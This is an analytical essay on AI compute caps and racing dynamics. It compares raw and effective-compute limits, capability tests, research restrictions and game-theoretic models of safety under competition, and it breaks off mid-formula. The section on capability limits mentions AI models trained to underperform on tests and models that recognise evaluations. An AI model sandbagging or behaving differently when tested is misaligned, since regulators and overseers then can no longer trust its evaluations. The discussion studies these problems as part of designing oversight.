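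*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how much models trained with the same compute differ in performance. It compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. For each model, it separates the effect of training compute from the effects of general progress in the field, the developer's usual efficiency and factors specific to that model.

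At the frontier, training compute accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of performance because compute varied so much. The top model at the end of the period used nearly 5,000 times as much as the top model at the start. A cap that holds every frontier developer to the same compute removes that variation, so the winner depends on the other factors.

Those factors are large. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from each unit of compute and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If a typical model scores 50 per cent, that 41-fold gap is roughly the difference between scoring 65 and 35 (own calculation). On a test of hard mathematics, the gap was 186-fold, so focusing on one skill may decide a race in which that skill matters most.

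Models from the same company vary so much that the tie-breaker is uncertain. Suppose one developer's methods are on average three times as efficient as its rival's, and each releases one model trained at the limit. If their models vary as much as those in the study, the more efficient developer's model wins about 70 per cent of the time (own calculation). In Szech's model, that win rate is just enough to start driving the laggard out under a cap of $2 billion, but far too low under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. The true win rate is probably higher, because the study includes many small and specialised models, and developers take more care over their flagships.

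Mertens and colleagues can't say exactly what gives a developer its advantage, but they suggest better datasets, fine-tuning methods, engineering and "teacher" models, whose output developers use to train other models. Data is a natural tie-breaker under a compute cap, since a FLOP limit doesn't restrict spending on data collection, and a collection built up over years is a head start in the strict sense. Post-training, the work that turns a pretrained model into a useful product, is another tie-breaker. Most legal definitions count the compute it uses but not the skill of the people who design it. Epoch AI estimates that new reinforcement learning methods could replace nine-tenths of a model's pretraining compute, which suggests how much that skill can matter. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute from each model's size and the amount of training text, so some of what looks like efficiency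 may come from heavy post-training.

There is less evidence about customers and about compute for running models. Customers who dislike switching are like voters who prefer the incumbent, and they would let an established company win whenever the models were about equally good. Customers also show a developer where its model fails. A company with more chips can let its model reason for longer on each question, or serve more people at a lower price. A cap on training compute doesn't restrict either of these uses.

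Developers can keep buying some of these advantages after the cap binds, and they would have good reason to. In the contest without luck, a developer slightly behind at the limit expects to gain nothing, while one slightly ahead expects to gain its prize value minus the cost of training at the limit. Under a cap of $2 billion, moving from just behind to just ahead is worth $4 billion to the laggard and $8 billion to the leader (own calculation). If both can buy data and running compute on the same terms, the hard cap becomes a soft one. Total spending and the odds then return to their uncapped levels, but more of the money goes to things other than training.

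Loyal customers and experienced researchers are harder to buy quickly, and the developer that has them may not be the richest. Anthropic, for example, believes it trains more efficiently than most of its rivals. If it is right, a cap that brought every frontier developer down to 10²⁶ FLOP would probably favour Anthropic, however much the others were willing to spend.

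## Choose between raw and efficiency-adjusted compute

A FLOP limit treats two developers alike only if their methods are equally good. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well, with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A nominal cap would allow both companies the same number of FLOP, while a cap on effective compute would allow the less efficient company more, so that both could train equally good models. In Pilz and colleagues' notation, the nominal cap limits the compute budget b, and the effective-compute cap limits f_a(b), what the developer gets from it.

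Legislators have so far chosen limits on raw compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, and the four that specify thresholds all use raw FLOP or operations per second. Raw FLOP are much easier to count than efficiency-adjusted compute, but when methods differ, raw and efficiency-adjusted caps have nearly opposite effects on the race.

### When the leader gets three times as much from each FLOP

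Suppose the leader's methods are three times as efficient as the laggard's, and both pay the same price for compute. We measure a model by x, the cost in billions of dollars for the laggard to train it. The leader can train the same model for x/3 billion dollars.

Without a cap, the laggard never goes above x = 6. The leader can match that for $2 billion and keep 10 − 2 = 8. Che and Gale show that the earlier reasoning still works when costs differ. The laggard must expect to gain nothing, so the probability that the leader's model is no better than x is L(x) = x/6. The leader must gain 8 from every model it might train, so for the laggard's lottery

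10 × G(x) − x/3 = 8, which means G(x) = 0.8 + x/30.

The laggard stays out 80 per cent of the time and wins half the races it enters, so the leader wins 90 per cent of the time.

Now add a nominal cap that costs $2 billion to use in full, or about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the earlier price. The laggard can reach x = 2 and the leader x = 6. But the leader needs only slightly more than 2 to beat anything the laggard can train, and that costs it about $670 million, just over a third of its allowance. It can be sure of keeping 10 − 0.67 = 9.33, so

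10 × G(x) − x/3 = 9.33, which means G(x) = 0.933 + x/30.

The laggard now stays out 93 per cent of the time. The leader trains just past x = 2 two-thirds of the time and trains less otherwise, so a laggard that enters wins only one race in six. The leader's chance of winning is 1 − (1/15 × 1/6), or about 99 per cent.

An effective-compute cap set at the laggard's output for $2 billion would hold both developers to x = 2. The leader could use only 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the laggard 9 × 10²⁶. If both train at the limit, they tie, and each wins half the time. The laggard expects to gain 6/2 − 2 = 1 and the leader 10/2 − 0.67 = 4.33, so both stay in the race.

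| Rule | Leader wins | Laggard stays out | Leader's average spending | Laggard's average spending | Leader's expected gain | Laggard's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 90% | 80% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Nominal cap | 99% | 93% | 0.56 | 0.07 | 9.3 | 0 |
| Effective-compute cap | 50% | never | 0.67 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 1.0 |

(Own calculations, in billions of dollars.)

As with a head start, the size of the advantage hardly matters. A leader whose methods are only 1 per cent better would still win about 97 per cent of the time under the nominal cap.

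The effective-compute cap makes the race closer but raises total spending from $1.6 billion to about $2.7 billion, while the nominal cap cuts it to about $0.6 billion. When the two developers had equally efficient methods, no cap could double total spending. That limit doesn't hold here because an efficient leader spends so little in the uncapped race. An effective-compute cap that costs the laggard between $1.2 billion and $3 billion to reach raises total spending, by up to two and a half times (own calculation).

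The two caps differ less in the simple Tullock contest, where luck also affects who wins. The more efficient leader wins 83 per cent of the time without a cap, 75 per cent under a nominal cap that limits each developer's total spending to $225 million, and 50 per cent under the matching effective-compute cap (own calculation). The nominal cap is still better for the leader than the effective-compute cap, but it is no longer better than having no cap, because it stops the leader from outspending the laggard and leaves it only the advantage of its better methods.

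### What each rule rewards

Suppose the two developers begin with equally good methods, then one does research that triples its efficiency while the other does not improve. The value of that research depends heavily on whether the cap limits raw or efficiency-adjusted compute.

| Rule | Gain to the leader from tripling its efficiency | Gain to the laggard |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $4.0 billion | $2.7 billion |
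| Nominal cap costing $2 billion | $6.3 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Effective-compute cap at the same level | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion |

(Own calculations.)

Better methods are worth more under the nominal cap than in the uncapped race, because they become the only way to build a better model. Under the effective-compute cap, they only save money on chips. A regulator who adopts a nominal cap to slow AI down therefore also gives developers more incentive to find the algorithms that will weaken the cap.

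A compute limit is itself a partial check on this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) argues that some of the most valuable methods look unimpressive in small training runs, so a limit makes them harder to discover as well as to use. But developers under a nominal cap have no use for methods that help only above it. They need methods that help at permitted sizes, and they can test those freely.

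The effective-compute cap has a different problem, because a developer's allowance depends on how good officials think its methods are. Suppose the leader's true multiplier is 3 and it persuades the regulator that it is 2.97. The leader may then train a model 1 per cent beyond the laggard's limit. In a contest without luck, this turns a tie into a near-certain win and is worth $5 billion. The same deception is worth about $3 billion to the laggard (own calculation). In a real race a 1 per cent edge would be worth far less, but a large error would still matter. If the regulator put the multiplier at 1.5, the leader could train with twice the laggard's effective compute, and in the Tullock contest under a tight cap it would win two-thirds of the time.

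Honest mistakes do similar damage. Even if they favour each developer equally often, a known mistake gives the developer it favours a head start in that race.

### How to measure effective compute

The first step is to choose a reference method. Gundlach and colleagues define a new method's multiplier, f(C), so that the new method with C/f(C) FLOP matches the performance of the reference method with C FLOP. A cap on effective compute is therefore a limit on performance, expressed as the number of FLOP the reference method would need to reach it. The choice of reference matters because officials will have to measure the multiplier in small runs and apply the result to large ones. If they could measure it exactly at the cap, the choice would affect only the units.

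The efficiency multiplier often changes with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They also consider a series of "mixture-of-experts" Transformers, which use only part of the network for each word, trained with increasing amounts of compute. The series appears to become 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but it has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers and so shows no progress relative to them. A regulator should therefore pick a recent reference method, ideally one whose performance improves with compute at about the same rate as that of the models being assessed.

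The next step is to train the reference method at several sizes, fit a curve of performance against compute, and find where a developer's model would fall on it. If the model used 10²⁶ FLOP and the curve shows that the reference method would need 3 × 10²⁶ to match it, the multiplier is 3. A single reference run at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $675 million, so officials would more likely stop at 10²⁴ FLOP, for about $2 million, and extrapolate. Even that would improve on current research. Epoch AI notes that Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated to 10²³.

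Multiplying together official credits from a published list of techniques would overstate a developer's efficiency, though it would take less work. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested separately, the total gain over the LSTM was 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7-fold. A developer judged by such a list would get credit for nearly three times its real efficiency, and its FLOP allowance would shrink accordingly.

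A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun already measures efficiency against a fixed target. Entrants race to train a small model on eight H100 chips until it predicts text with a set accuracy. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds the contest a useful model of algorithmic progress but warns that it misses effects of scale and that entrants tailor their methods to the benchmark. Companies with billions of dollars at stake would presumably tailor their methods too, but to look less efficient.

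Post-training is harder to include. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that applied in mid-2025 required a full safety assessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed. Anthropic planned to measure effective compute during pretraining, on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science, and called the method an open research question. It had no measure for later improvements such as fine-tuning and better prompting, so it went by time instead and reassessed after six months' worth had accumulated. A company can use such a rule for its own planning, but a binding cap would need a numerical measure of these improvements.

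Training on another model's output also causes difficulty. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the compute. That looks like an efficiency multiplier of more than 30, but it was possible only because somebody had already trained the larger model. If the regulator counts such copying as an efficiency gain, a follower that copies gets a tiny allowance, but if it doesn't, developers can use copying to get round the cap.

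Efficiency also depends on the task. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on its overall capability index, by 166 to 164. Astra also set the record in mathematics, but Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164. A regulator would therefore credit Astra with more effective compute if it measured mathematical ability, but Fable if it measured programming. The fair choice depends on which abilities the cap is meant to contain. If the cap is meant to contain AI that speeds up AI research, software engineering should probably get more weight.

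Officials could avoid calibration runs by inferring efficiency from models already released. Estimates of yearly progress made this way range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold in Epoch AI's survey. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 16-fold to 60-fold by drawing lines through the most efficient models at each level of capability. A reader commenting on it objected that a few models drive the result, mainly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for poor methods. The objection seems right if the aim is to track the best available methods. But a regulator comparing two companies needs the multiplier to capture such differences, and many of the usual statistical models assume that every developer has the same efficiency at any one time.

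In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend against using effective compute in regulation, partly because nobody can know it before a run ends. They also point out that publishing effective compute next to raw compute could expose a company's algorithmic progress, since anyone could divide one by the other. Newer research strengthens their case because it explains why the multiplier is unstable but hasn't produced one that two hostile companies would both accept.

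### Limits on capability

If an effective-compute cap limits performance, officials could limit performance directly, without converting it into FLOP. In the example, both developers would still stop at x = 2 and tie. The two rules differ in what officials must learn and what companies must reveal.

| Rule | What officials need to know | What developers have to disclose | When officials can apply it |
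|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal cap | FLOP used | Chip use, or model size and amount of data | Before training |
| Effective-compute cap | FLOP and each developer's multiplier | How good its methods are | Before training, but only with a forecast |
| Capability limit | What the model can do at its best | Unreleased models | During training at the earliest |
| Research restriction | Which methods each run uses | Code, data and research records | Before training |

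The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses FLOP limits as a second choice to capability limits, because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. As a compromise, it would let inspectors examine partly trained models and halt a run that looks worrying. This reduces the harm from a surprise, but by the time a run is halted, the developer has already built some of what the limit was meant to prevent.

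Testing a finished model can show that it has an ability, but a poor score may mean only that the testers prompted it badly or that the developer trained it to fail. Lifland and colleagues would give outside evaluators access to internal models and include private tests in the index. To catch deliberate underperformance, they suggest fine-tuning the model on the relevant tasks and having AI auditors search the company's research for signs of training to fail. They think this would probably work. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, is less confident because models increasingly recognise tests. He would treat an unexplained jump in scores only as a reason to investigate.

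A company that hides a model's ability from regulators also has to hide it from customers, and so loses sales. This gives companies some reason not to hide abilities, but only in models they release, and the model a company keeps for its own research may be the one that decides the race.

Small disagreements about the tests would also have large effects. Frontier scores on Epoch AI's index have risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared (*Trends in AI*, 2026). Under a law that allowed 7 points a year, the three-point gap between Fable and Astra in software engineering would equal about five months of permitted progress (own calculation).

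Lifland and colleagues also propose a limit that needs no test. Companies could use an AI system for AI research only if its training had finished at least nine months earlier. Auditors would have to decide which work counts as AI research, but they could read the system's age from the training records.

Capability tests can also support a nominal cap. Heim and Koessler would use compute to select models for scrutiny and tests to decide what happens to them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would use test results to recalibrate the FLOP threshold as methods improve. Both proposals keep the simple count and avoid a separate multiplier for each company. But a single threshold still favours the most efficient developer. If the regulator in the example lowered the nominal cap until even the leader could not exceed x = 2, full use would cost $670 million and the laggard could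 reach only x = 0.67. The leader would win 99.9 per cent of the time (own calculation). A regulator who cares about dangerous models and not about who wins could reasonably accept that result.

### Restricting the methods, or publishing them

Raw and effective compute are the same if everyone uses the same methods. The draft treaty comes close to requiring this. For training runs that need official approval, inspectors would accept only code that uses techniques on a set list. Developers would have to show inspectors all the training code and data, but inspectors could not take any of it away.

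A list of techniques covers only part of what determines a developer's efficiency. Epoch AI thinks better data may account for much of the progress usually credited to algorithms. Scher suggests limits on AI-generated data or on the subjects it covers, but admits that improvements in data would be hard to define in an agreement, let alone detect.

Enforcing a ban on the research itself would be far more intrusive. Scher lists 28 ways to verify a ban, including resident auditors, monitoring software on researchers' computers and automated review of a company's code. An AI reviewer might protect trade secrets by reporting only violations, provided the inspectors could trust it and confirm that it saw everything. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

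Much of the research would be hard to find anyway. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP, to develop. That much compute costs roughly $2,250 at the earlier price (own calculation). Using a discovery in a frontier model still takes a large cluster, where inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods. Such restrictions are therefore more likely to keep new algorithms out of declared data centres than to stop people from inventing them.

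*AI 2040: Plan A* would make all AI research public, which would equalise methods by letting the laggard copy the leader. If the laggard could copy everything the leader knew, both would get three times as much from each FLOP. Under the $2 billion nominal cap they would tie, but at x = 6 instead of x = 2. The regulator could then cut the cap by two-thirds. Each would reach x = 2 for about $670 million, and total spending would be $1.3 billion, half as much as under the effective-compute cap (own calculation).

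Under full publication, no official would have to estimate anyone's multiplier, and a company that invented a better method would gain little from it because its rival would have it too. However, the leading company and its country would lose the company's most valuable secrets. Lifland and colleagues support full publication as part of an international deal but think it would be less desirable for the United States to do this alone.

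## Check what the cap does to safety work

A developer that is far enough ahead can delay a release for more testing and still win. A cap that lets its rival catch up removes that margin, though a leader with better methods may stay ahead under the same cap. But a cap also keeps some chips and money out of training, and developers could use them for safety research instead. Which effect is stronger depends partly on what the cap counts.

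### Whether the cap counts safety compute

Suppose a $2 billion cap covers all the compute a developer buys, including compute for safety, and both developers in the example spend up to it. A developer that then moves a single dollar from capability to safety loses the tie, which costs the leader $5 billion or the laggard $3 billion. If the cap covers only capability work, a dollar of safety costs a dollar. The difference would be smaller if luck also affected who wins, but precautions would still cost more under a cap that counts safety compute.

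Some safety compute counts toward the per-model thresholds now in law. If legislators turned one of these thresholds into a hard cap, training a model to refuse dangerous requests would use up FLOP that could have made it better at coding, but safety experiments on other models would not count toward that model's cap. A limit on chips or data centres restricts the compute available for all safety work. Lifland and colleagues' share rule includes a safety minimum, which would stop developers from getting ahead by doing less than the minimum.

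### How a smaller lead reduces caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI, where e is the team's "enmity". At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

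Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s × (1 − e). It therefore accepts defeat if

s × (1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without provoking the laggard, so its safety is Δ/e, or 1 if the gap Δ is larger than e.

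| Leader's capability gap | Leader's safety, enmity of 0.8 | Leader's safety, enmity of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 50% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

(Own calculations from the formula.)

Narrowing the gap doesn't reduce safety as long as the gap stays above e, the level of enmity between the teams. Below e, safety falls in proportion to the gap, and when the gap is zero, the teams undercut each other until neither takes any precautions. Less enmity makes a small gap safer, but when the gap is zero, it helps only if the teams are completely indifferent to who wins.

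One way to add compute to this model is to treat c as a budget that each team divides between performance and safety. Suppose the leader has a budget of 1, the laggard has 0.8, and enmity is 0.8. Without a cap, the leader's safety is 25 per cent. A cap that holds both total budgets to 0.8 removes the gap, and safety falls to zero. A cap of 0.4 on performance alone raises safety instead. Both teams reach the limit and tie, which leaves the leader 0.6 for safety and the laggard 0.4. If a coin toss decides the winner, safety averages 50 per cent.

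A performance cap improves safety only if it is below 0.65 (own calculation). A looser cap lets a less careful developer compete without freeing much compute. At 0.7, the leader has 0.3 left for safety and the laggard only 0.1. Since the laggard now wins half the time, average safety falls to 20 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also find that disaster can become more likely when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. If two teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.8, the probability of disaster is 37.5 per cent when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, and 59 per cent when everyone knows everyone's (own calculation from their formulas). Enforcing a cap requires developers to report their compute, and publishing those reports would show them how close their rivals are. But *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen,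 Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a later model in which revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a fiercely competitive race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

That exception fits Armstrong and colleagues' model well, because even the smallest advantage in score decides the race. The teams in the model also choose a safety level once and can't respond when a rival lowers its own. It's plausible that a team with a lead would be more cautious, but the result that safety falls to zero depends on these assumptions.

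### Laggards that gamble

A developer that is behind may be more reckless than one that has caught up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that must decide whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the states are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly close, the laggard cuts corners on safety while it is behind, and catching up lowers the shared risk. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up, so closing the gap adds risk.

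A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a disaster costs the laggard 1 and losing costs it e. If it waits, it loses with probability ℓ. If it deploys at once, it causes a disaster with probability d and wins with probability w, and otherwise it is back where it started. Deploying at once is better if

d + (1 − d − w) × ℓe < ℓe, which means ℓe > d/(d + w).

If d and w are both 20 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.5. With e = 0.8, a laggard that expects to lose 90 per cent of the time gambles, because ℓe is 0.72, which is above 0.5. If it draws level and expects to lose only half the time, ℓe falls to 0.4 and it waits. It would also wait while behind if e were 0.5, or if its hasty attempt had only a 5 per cent chance of winning (own calculation).

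A cap that brings the laggard level with the leader could therefore make the laggard more careful and the leader less careful. Anyone judging the cap should look at what the laggard is doing now. If it already releases models with little testing because it sees no other way to win, there is less caution to lose.

### Scarcer compute

Jensen and colleagues let two developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Write X_p for the compute each uses on performance and X_s for the compute it uses on safety. Leaving out constants,

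p = X_p^β and s = X_s^α × p^(−θ).

Here p is performance and s is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance, respectively, improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder a more capable model is to make safe. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. If there is a disaster, no one gets the prize and each developer loses a further d.

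If a developer halves both kinds of compute, s changes by a factor of 2^(θβ − α). Scarcer compute therefore improves safety only if θ > α/β, which becomes θ > 1 if safety and performance both grow with the square root of compute. Jensen and colleagues find the same condition for a rise in the price of compute when the developers are identical. They checked their claims by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them.

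A cap on capability compute alone lowers p without reducing X_s, so it improves safety whenever θ is above zero. This condition is much easier to meet than the one for a cap on all compute. With α = β = θ = ½, halving all compute lowers the odds of safety by 16 per cent, but halving only capability compute raises them by 19 per cent. Identical developers may change their safety budgets in response, but not by enough to reverse the improvement. If θ is zero, they don't change them at all (own calculation).

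When the developers are unequal, the cap also changes how much each would lose in a disaster. In the running example, the leader has a 70 per cent chance of a $10 billion prize, so it has $7 billion at stake, while the laggard has $1.8 billion. If a cap makes their chances equal, the leader's stake falls to $5 billion and the laggard's rises to $3 billion (own calculation), which gives the leader less reason to spend on safety and the laggard more.

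Jensen and colleagues study subsidies that widen or narrow such a gap. If θ is high, discounting compute for the more productive developer improves safety more than giving its rival the same discount, because it relieves the pressure on the leader. If θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, helping the weaker one is better. They think a high θ is more likely, which is a reason to worry about narrowing the gap. But when θ is very high, giving no discount is safest, because any extra compute makes the race more dangerous. A small advantage can also do harm in cases where an overwhelming one would help by letting the developer stop worrying about its rival and concentrate on safety.

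*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of cognitive work at least as well as people. In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical level.

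When there are few firms, each expects to gain from achieving AGI, and extra resources can make the result safer because firms spend some of those resources on safety. A general cap on resources would then raise the risk. With more firms than the critical number, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that this is because a firm that stays out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. Extra resources raise the risk in such a race, so a cap would lower it.

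The critical number depends on how much firms expect AGI to be worth and how dangerous they think it is. Some AI executives warn of catastrophe while spending billions on the race, which is consistent with a frontier market above the critical number but doesn't prove it. If legislators can't tell whether the market is above that number, a cap that exempts safety compute is the more cautious choice, because it keeps the resources that make a small market safer.

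### A common limit on capability research

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes developers that are equal from the start, so a limit has no lead to erase. Three labs each devote a fixed share of their compute to capability research and 5 per cent to safety, and use the rest to serve customers. The race runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, a span Gan calls the takeoff period. Every month of it carries some chance of a catastrophe that wipes out all three labs. This hazard grows as models improve and shrinks as safety knowledge accumulates.

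Each lab has to decide whether to accept another month of delay. Suppose first that a common rule sets one research share for all three labs. Arriving a month later reduces the value of what they hope to win by 0.25 per cent, because they discount the future. It doesn't affect who wins, since all three are delayed equally. The labs therefore accept the month if it lowers their cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent.

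A racing lab demands far more. If it alone delays, it loses the same 0.25 per cent, and its poorer chance of winning costs it another 2.5 per cent. Gan also assumes that each lab causes a third of the total hazard, so its delay removes only a third of what a delay by all three would. The fall in hazard from a common delay would have to be three times its loss to make the lab slow down:

3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) ≈ 8.3%.

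At that point the racing labs use half their compute for capability research and finish in 18 months. If they all follow the rule that is best for them jointly, the takeoff period lasts 69 months.

| Rule or race | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, early arrival matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
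| Racing, early arrival matters twice as much | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| No prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Best common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

(Gan's results, rounded.)

The common rule is very strict at first. For a developer with the equivalent of 600,000 H100s, 0.06 per cent is 360 chips. But compute doubles every six months in the model, so after 69 months that share is about 1.7 times the lab's entire starting compute (own calculation). A fixed FLOP cap would not grow like this. The 69-month figure therefore applies to a rising limit on research, and a permanent ceiling on training could have a very different result.

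Gan also finds that publication could replace the rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would take account of the full hazard its research adds. The labs would then slow to the coordinated pace without a limit. This strengthens the case for the open research in *AI 2040: Plan A*, though in practice labs publish late and leave out a good deal.

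### How far the assumptions drive the figures

Gan takes the 18 months of racing and the 75 per cent probability of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then adjusts how much early arrival matters until the labs choose to spend half their compute on research. The model is therefore not evidence that competition produces a race of that speed, because Gan chose the strength of competition to produce it. The race is sensitive to this choice: the research share falls to 8 per cent if early arrival matters half as much, and rises to 95 per cent if it matters twice as much.

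The 69-month result depends on the assumed danger. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the best common share rises to 0.72 per cent and the takeoff lasts about 48 months (own calculation from Gan's formula). The rule then lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25 per cent to about 4. If the probability at full speed is below about 12 per cent, the labs don't choose a 50 per cent research share, however strong the competition. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, though for a broader question than the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed takeoff.

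Delay also helps only because safety knowledge grows during it. In Gan's baseline, half of that growth needs no dedicated compute. If safety knowledge didn't grow, slowing down would only prolong the exposure to danger, so the racing labs wouldn't do it and the common rule wouldn't require it. The model also leaves out any harm from advanced AI after the takeoff period.

The direction of the result is more robust, since coordination is slower and safer than racing in every case Gan reports. It is less certain how much of the difference comes from the prize for speed, because the estimate depends on what is changed first. When catastrophe at full speed has a 75 per cent probability, removing the prize first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and coordination. If each lab first has to count all the hazard it adds, removing the prize afterwards closes only 39 per cent of the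 gap.

### Requiring more safety work

Legislators could require more safety research without limiting the speed of capability research. Gan tests this by raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent. The labs respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of their compute, because delay reduces the danger less when safety is greater. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent. It would have fallen to about 46 per cent if the labs had kept capability research at 50 per cent, so their speeding up removes roughly a quarter of the benefit (own calculation from Gan's formulas). With the same safety share and the best common limit on research, the probability is about 4 per cent.

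If the labs use 25 per cent of their compute for safety and 75 per cent for capability research, they have none left for customers. They accept this because Gan assumes they earn nothing from customers during the race. A real company would lose its revenue and probably its investors, so the 75 per cent is better read as an upper limit. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed, so Gan concludes that it may lower risk but would not slow the race.

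A real rule would have to specify where the extra safety compute comes from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single lab that may take it from customers or from capability research. If customers give up 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, the lab can raise its safety share of compute from 5 to about 15 per cent without slowing research, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 per cent. If the lab does more of the safety work early, the probability falls further, to 51 per cent, because early knowledge protects every later model.

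Taking the compute from capability research also gives safety researchers more time, but it delays the finished models and the switch of research chips to serving customers. In Gan's baseline, taking compute from customers is cheaper if they can use the research chips as soon as those are free. Taking it from research becomes cheaper if capability research uses more than 64 per cent of the lab's compute. In Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73 per cent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which points towards cutting research. But that figure also includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64 per cent.

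Any fixed share is harder to set when safety work also improves capability. A regulator that sets the shares without knowing whether this happens could end up with a probability of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than an informed regulator would, at the same cost to customers. If safety work never improves capability, not knowing how productive it is raises that probability by at most 0.15 points. Auditors should therefore find out what counts as safety research before they worry about how well it works.

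### When only one lab holds back

A lab can also adopt the limit without waiting for a law. In Gan's model of three racing labs, if one cuts capability research to 0.06 per cent, the coordinated level, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction from applying the same limit to all three. A milder cut by one lab, to 10 per cent, achieves a similar fraction. It lowers the probability to 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if all three labs make the same cut.

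Most of this improvement comes from the lab that slows down. Even if its rivals had not responded, the probability would have fallen to about 61 per cent (own calculation). This figure depends on each lab causing a third of the danger. If the two fastest labs caused most of it, restraint by the third would achieve less.

If one lab slows down, its rivals may not follow. In Gan's model, they slow down in response to a small cut if the prize is large compared with what each lab keeps whoever wins, and speed up if the prize is small. The model's baseline is exactly on the line between these two cases. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a more hopeful result, that rivals slow down when a firm can credibly commit to more safety. A firm that hopes to lead by example therefore needs a commitment that its rivals believe, and some reason to think they won't take its place.

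### When firms slow down without a law

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more optimistic result, because its firms can watch each other and change speed at any time. Each of two firms chooses how fast to raise its capability, at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

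Suppose the firms start level with safety and the risk of disaster is a constant λ per unit of time whenever the frontier is ahead of safety. Write r for the rate at which they discount future profits. If both race forever, each has a value of 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) relative to its current profit. If both keep pace with safety, each has 1/(r − g(α − β)). They do better by racing if

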